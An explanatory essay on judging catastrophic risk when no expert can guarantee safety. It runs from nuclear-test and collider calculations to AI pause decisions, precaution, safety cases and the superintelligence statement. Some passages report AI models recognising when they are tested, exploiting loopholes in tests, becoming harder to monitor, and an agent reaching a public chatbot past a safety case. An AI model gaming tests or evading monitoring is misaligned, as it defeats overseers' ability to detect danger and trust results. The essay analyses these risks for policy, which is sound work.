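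Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than seemed likely. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at more than 100 billion degrees, much hotter than the bombs then under consideration could make the air, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The physicists concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

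The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had been willing to accept a risk of about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no probability, though people often repeat this figure as the result of the calculation.

Another calculation from the same weapons programme was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion equivalent to 4–8 million tonnes of TNT, but it was 15 million. The designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

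The Castle Bravo explosion was almost twice as large as the top of the predicted range. An error of that size would have exceeded the smallest safety margin in the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is imperfect because that margin applied only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach, and it already included pessimistic assumptions. But Castle Bravo shows that capable scientists who know the stakes can leave out something important.

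Particle colliders raised similar fears, including that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. A 1999 analysis developed this argument for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

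The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument ignored the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year. The experts had overlooked this effect, but correcting for it did not reveal any danger.

For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) answered it with a series of arguments, each of which would matter only if the previous one failed:

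1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
3. If they were stable and had no charge, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed many of the dense stars that astronomers can see.

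Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No expert could justify so small a number as the overall risk, which includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Someone who had made one safety argument every second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10¹⁷, and a single bad one would imply an error rate far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

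### If the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for this problem. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

The first term covers the case where the experts' argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it isn't. A safety report usually estimates only P(*X*|*A*), the risk if its own argument is correct.

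Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The risk from a flawed argument is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The risk if the argument is sound adds very little to this, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

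The next table keeps the stated risk at one in a billion and varies the other two numbers, all of which are illustrations.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

In the first row, replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would leave the answer at one in a million. Once the stated risk is far below the chance of an error, reducing it further barely changes the answer.

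Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in the experts' argument could mean they had overstated the danger. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty to rise, so allowing for a flaw should raise it. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99.9999% sure that a technology will kill everyone should become less sure after allowing for a flaw in the argument.

The formula is useful only when someone has identified a way in which an action could be catastrophic. Otherwise it could seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

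### Where could the last two numbers come from?

Error rates elsewhere in science give a rough idea of how often safety arguments are flawed. In one large database of medical papers, journals have retracted about six in every 100,000. By one statistical estimate, they would retract between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is higher. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

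People who assess risks to the whole world presumably take extra care, but long arguments give them more chances to make a mistake. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the strangelet analysis. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the stated annual risk.

Assessors can also estimate separately the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly and that the arithmetic is right. If those chances were 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument would have a 98.8% chance of being sound. The arithmetic is the easiest to check, because other people can repeat it. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Repeating the arithmetic would not have helped at Castle Bravo,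 because the model was incomplete.

A second, independent argument helps much more. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the original example, this lowers the overall risk from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if both arguments share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the overall risk is about one in ten million, roughly 50 times as high. A government that asks two groups for advice should find out what the groups have in common, such as their training, their data or their employer.

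Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people then alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure would need a substantial argument to support it. This standard is hard to meet because any new argument could also be wrong.

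One practical way to judge an expert assurance is to ask what evidence would remain if the argument behind it failed. A mistake in the theory of black holes, for example, would not change the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, or that earlier colliders did no harm. The physicists of 1945 had less evidence of this kind, since nobody had set off a nuclear explosion before. Superintelligent AI would have no natural equivalent either, so a flaw in the argument for its safety would leave very little other evidence that it was safe.

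Minor failures, such as when an AI agent reached a public chatbot despite OpenAI's safety case, can provide some data. If companies published all their safety cases and recorded which ones failed, outsiders could estimate how often such arguments are flawed and how much harm usually follows. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would still have to extrapolate far beyond the worst failure on record, as researchers must do with solar storms.

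## What follows when no expert can guarantee the outcome?

An expert guarantee is an assurance from qualified people that something will or will not happen, strong enough to act on without hedging. Nobody can give one for superintelligent AI, and few could have given one for any major technology when it was new. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to go ahead.

### Three missing guarantees

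Nobody can guarantee that superintelligence will arrive, that it will be safe if it does, or that a halt would work without causing harm. People often mention only the uncertainty that supports their position. A supporter of a ban says nobody can promise safety, an opponent says nobody can promise that foreign rivals would stop too, and a sceptic says nobody can promise that the technology will ever exist. All three can be right, so none of these points settles what to do.

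If no expert can guarantee that a technology is safe, the chance of disaster could still be anything from tiny to nearly certain, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that disaster is likely. No airline can guarantee a safe landing, yet almost every flight lands safely. Allowing for flaws in an expert's safety argument can raise an estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, which is still low.

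The opposite mistake is to continue work because nobody can prove it is dangerous. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, but they could not prove it. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe. Managers approved the launch, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died.

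Finding no evidence of danger is reassuring only if the search would probably have detected the danger. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong. If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to 1.1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to 8.2%. AI tests may be getting worse at catching dangerous systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

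### When is delay worth its cost?

Let *L* be the loss if a disaster happens and *C* the cost of a delay, measured in the same units. The delay is worth its cost if:

(reduction in the chance of disaster) × *L* > *C*

If, for illustration, *C* is 1% of *L*, the delay must reduce the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The size of this reduction matters more than the size of the danger.

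| Chance of disaster without the delay | Chance with the delay | Reduction | Worth a cost of 1% of *L*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 0.5 points | No |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | Yes |
| 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.3 points | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5 points | No |

Someone who thinks disaster is as likely as not should still reject a delay that achieves almost nothing. The earlier threshold of 0.75 percentage points for a one-year delay to AI came from the same rule.

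A halt might also fail, or make matters worse if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. Let *h* be the chance that the halt holds, *r* the reduction in the chance of disaster if it does, and *k* the increase if it doesn't. The expected reduction is:

*hr* − (1 − *h*)*k*

Suppose a halt would reduce the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points if it holds and raise that chance by 3 if it fails. If the cost is 1% of *L* either way, the halt is worth trying when its chance of holding is above 57%. Its supporters therefore need to show that it would probably work, but they don't need to guarantee it. If a failed halt didn't raise the chance of disaster, the halt would break even at a 25% chance of holding.

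Doubt about whether superintelligence can be built weakens the case for a delay only to the extent that the delay has costs even if it can't be built, such as inspections and idle data centres. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone can build it, the expected benefit of a delay is half as large, because there may be no disaster to prevent. But the expected loss of cures and wealth is also halved, because there may be none to lose.

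### Irreversible steps and the value of learning

This rule treats the decision as a single choice, but people can often wait, learn something and choose again. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn gives waiting extra value when one of the options is irreversible.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 units if it is safe and causes an irreversible loss of 800 units if it is dangerous. The expected value of releasing it now is 90 − 80, or 10 units, so release looks worthwhile. Now suppose that a year of study would certainly reveal any danger but would reduce the value by 5 units whatever it found. People would then release the technology only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 90 − 5, or 85 units.

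The study doesn't have to be nearly that good to justify waiting. If it has a probability *q* of revealing a danger that exists, and never raises a false alarm, the expected value of waiting is 5 + 80*q*. Waiting is better than releasing the technology now if *q* is more than about 6%.

The answer changes if people can undo the harm. If they could withdraw a dangerous technology after losing only 40 units, releasing it at once would be worth 90 − 4, or 86 units, slightly more than waiting for a perfect study. Trying things out and correcting mistakes, as Collingridge recommended, is then the better policy.

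A long halt can also have irreversible effects. People die whom the technology might have saved, and a country may lose a lead that it can't regain. The argument for delay is strongest when developers can use the time to gather evidence without taking the dangerous step. OpenAI tried to do this during its August 2026 pause by using smaller training runs to test safeguards and study the models' behaviour, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

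On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its head, Dario Amodei, promised to extend the delay if safety had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Basing the end of a delay on what the company has learned makes more sense than setting a date in advance. But Anthropic will judge the progress itself, and a longer delay would cost it money.

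### Choosing without trusted probabilities

All these calculations require probabilities, and experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his estimate and adds that nobody can test such predictions.

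Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available choice would have, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The following payoffs are invented to compare the two rules.

| | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
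|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay and test | +80 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favours never building, and minimax regret favours delaying and testing. The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. Someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash.

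The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose anything else. AI arguably meets the first and third conditions, but a person with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the gains AI might bring. Choosing never to build AI could also end in catastrophe, for example if a secret project went ahead anyway, and maximin would then no longer clearly favour that choice.

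A robust choice does acceptably well across the range of plausible assumptions. With the payoffs above, delaying and testing has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is between 2% and 57%. Irving and the median researcher could therefore agree to delay and test even though they disagree about the risk.

This agreement depends on the tests working. Suppose they miss most dangers, so that delaying a dangerous technology leads to a loss of 900 instead of 60. Delaying is then never the best option. Building now is best if the probability of danger is below about 9%, and never building is best above that. People who recommend delay as a compromise have to explain what anyone would learn from it.

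### Who has to prove what?

Governments often avoid estimating probabilities by deciding who has to produce the evidence. The rules below include two versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious threat before scientists have established it. Governments adopted one at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners drew up the other in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin.

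| Rule | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The manufacturer must show that the drug works and is safe enough | Nobody may sell it |
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Somebody must identify a threat of serious or irreversible damage | Governments may not use doubt as an excuse to wait |
| Strong precaution (Wingspread) | The people behind an activity must show that it is safe | Governments should take precautions |
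| Safety case | The operator must show that a system is acceptably safe in its setting | The system should not operate |

People often cite drug approval as a model for regulating AI. American law has required evidence of safety since 1938, the year after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. But approval doesn't guarantee that a drug is safe. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could suffer the effect.

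Regulators accept uncertainty about a new drug because trials expose a few people at a time, the benefits may outweigh the harm, and they can withdraw the drug later. If nobody could switch off an AI, no such correction would be possible. An essay in Nautilus argues that companies should have to prove their AI products safe, and that probabilistic confidence about controlling AI is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. Taken literally, that standard is stricter than any medicine has met. The inability to correct a mistake is a reason to demand better evidence for such an AI than for a drug, but no amount of evidence would provide certainty.

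The Rio principle is much more modest. Under it, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but how much to do is left open. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI meets the Rio threshold because so many leading AI experts are now worried. It compares AI with climate change in the 1990s, when small island states answered calls to wait for conclusive proof by saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Expert alarm is good evidence that the threat is credible, but the islands could also point to a physical mechanism and a rising sea. A government applying the Rio principle to AI would still have to show that its measures were cost-effective.

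The Wingspread statement drops Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is self-defeating. Nearly every action, including nearly every regulation, carries some risk of harm. Closing nuclear plants may lead people to burn more coal, and keeping a drug off the market may let patients die. If a threat of harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids building a technology, banning it and everything in between. Sunstein thought the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

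In the debate over pausing AI, each side can use strong precaution against the other's policy. Amodei writes that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Supporters of a pause fear that nobody will be able to control the technology.

Defenders of precaution have two good replies. One is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein accepted a version of it for such cases, provided that people also weigh the costs and risks of the precautions. The other comes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argued in 2015 that a precaution must be judged by the same standard used to justify it. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to justify a ban, it is also enough to reject any ban that might cause a disaster. Supporters of a ban therefore need a stricter standard of evidence, one that the danger of the technology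 meets and the danger of the ban does not.

Steel's test addresses the paralysis objection, but it requires us to judge probabilities again. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with precautions for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Any such policy needs a probability above which the precautions begin. If the threshold is 5% and reasonable estimates range from 1% to 20%, nobody can say with confidence whether it has been met. One solution is to begin cheap precautions at a low probability and add expensive ones as the evidence grows, so that a small error in the probability has less effect on the policy.

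### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries have long had to act without guarantees, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they have historically used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they can do so openly.

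A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could support the main claim for an AI system by showing that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as systems become more capable. OpenAI could not use it for the hacking abilities of its Astra model, for example.

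British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Most of the people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

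OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, eight days after the chatbot incident that had exposed a false assumption in an earlier safety case. The company proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. New abilities emerge with each generation of AI, whereas nuclear engineers usually know what a plant's parts can do.

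卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, a step that might have helped with the Nimrod. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

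Giving several reviewers a veto makes a reckless decision less likely but false alarms more likely. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run. If they judge independently, all three will miss a flaw only 2.7% of the time, and at least one will block a safe run 27% of the time. But OpenAI's reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

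The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted they would be enough but thought following them fully would be far better than current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and its safety requirements were slowing the release of new models.

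Outside checks matter because a company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case has a strong interest in approving it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access. They also warned that models were becoming harder to monitor, which weakens any safety case that relies on monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

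### Acting on incomplete evidence

Governments must also decide when to act, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. A government that requires companies to report dangerous capabilities can repeal the rule if it proves useless, and will have learned something in the meantime. It can also state in advance what evidence would trigger a stricter measure, which makes it harder for anyone to change the standard once the results are known.

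Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated inconclusive evidence as a reason for caution but not for withholding the models. This is close to weak precaution, and it was easier because the safeguards cost much less than cancelling a release would have.

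### The superintelligence statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, is the best-known attempt to set conditions for further development. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

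The prohibition would cover the development of superintelligence as well as its release, but it would not ban all AI. Both conditions would have to hold before anyone lifted it, so scientists could not allow superintelligence on their own authority even if they all considered it safe. The signatories don't demand a guarantee, since they ask for neither proof nor a unanimous verdict.

Public support is the easier condition to measure. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64% of people in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement's position and 5% favoured the status quo. The scientific condition is much vaguer, because the statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or what evidence they should consider. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so they would have to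 judge the people building it as well as the methods. A method that works in a careful laboratory might not satisfy the condition if a careless one could use it too.

Leaders of the largest AI companies now accept conditions on AI development. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. On the same day, Amodei proposed that governments should block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

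The positions differ most in what happens if the evidence remains unclear. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the prohibition stays in force. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Apart from the thresholds, development therefore continues until evidence changes his mind. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the statement because developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before they continued. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as sufficient, and OpenAI accepts that applying the standards would require some judgement.

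### Can the conditions ever be met?

Some critics think nobody will ever be able to show that superintelligence is safe. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that AI will become inscrutable and uncontrollable, and that development should stop until people have properly debated safety.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offered a mathematical version of this argument in 2021. Suppose a program could examine any other program and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program *T*, we could write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful only if *T* finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether *T* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *T*, so no such checker can exist.

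The proof is sound, but it only rules out a single method that works for every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to be easy to check. Today's AI models are not easy to check, which is a more serious obstacle than Turing's theorem. But this difficulty comes from how developers currently build AI, which they could change.

Disagreement among scientists may be hard to overcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters discuss the risks for four months, their views hardly changed. If another decade of research had as little effect, a prohibition that could be lifted only by broad consensus would remain even if superintelligence had become safe. The prohibition could also be lifted too early, since experts can agree and be wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo were. Requiring systems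 to pass specific tests, set in advance by people with different views, would be easier to apply than requiring consensus. It would also give developers a definite goal, although they might learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer.

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If the critics are right that nobody can ever demonstrate safety, the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition would also be permanent.

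A permanent ban is harder to justify than a delay because it gives up everything superintelligence would have provided. With the invented payoffs used earlier, and tests that catch few dangers, never building is the best choice only if the chance of danger is above about 9%. Even if nobody can prove superintelligence safe, the chance may be lower than that. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore also need evidence that disaster is reasonably likely, such as failures to control existing systems that get more serious as the systems become more capable.
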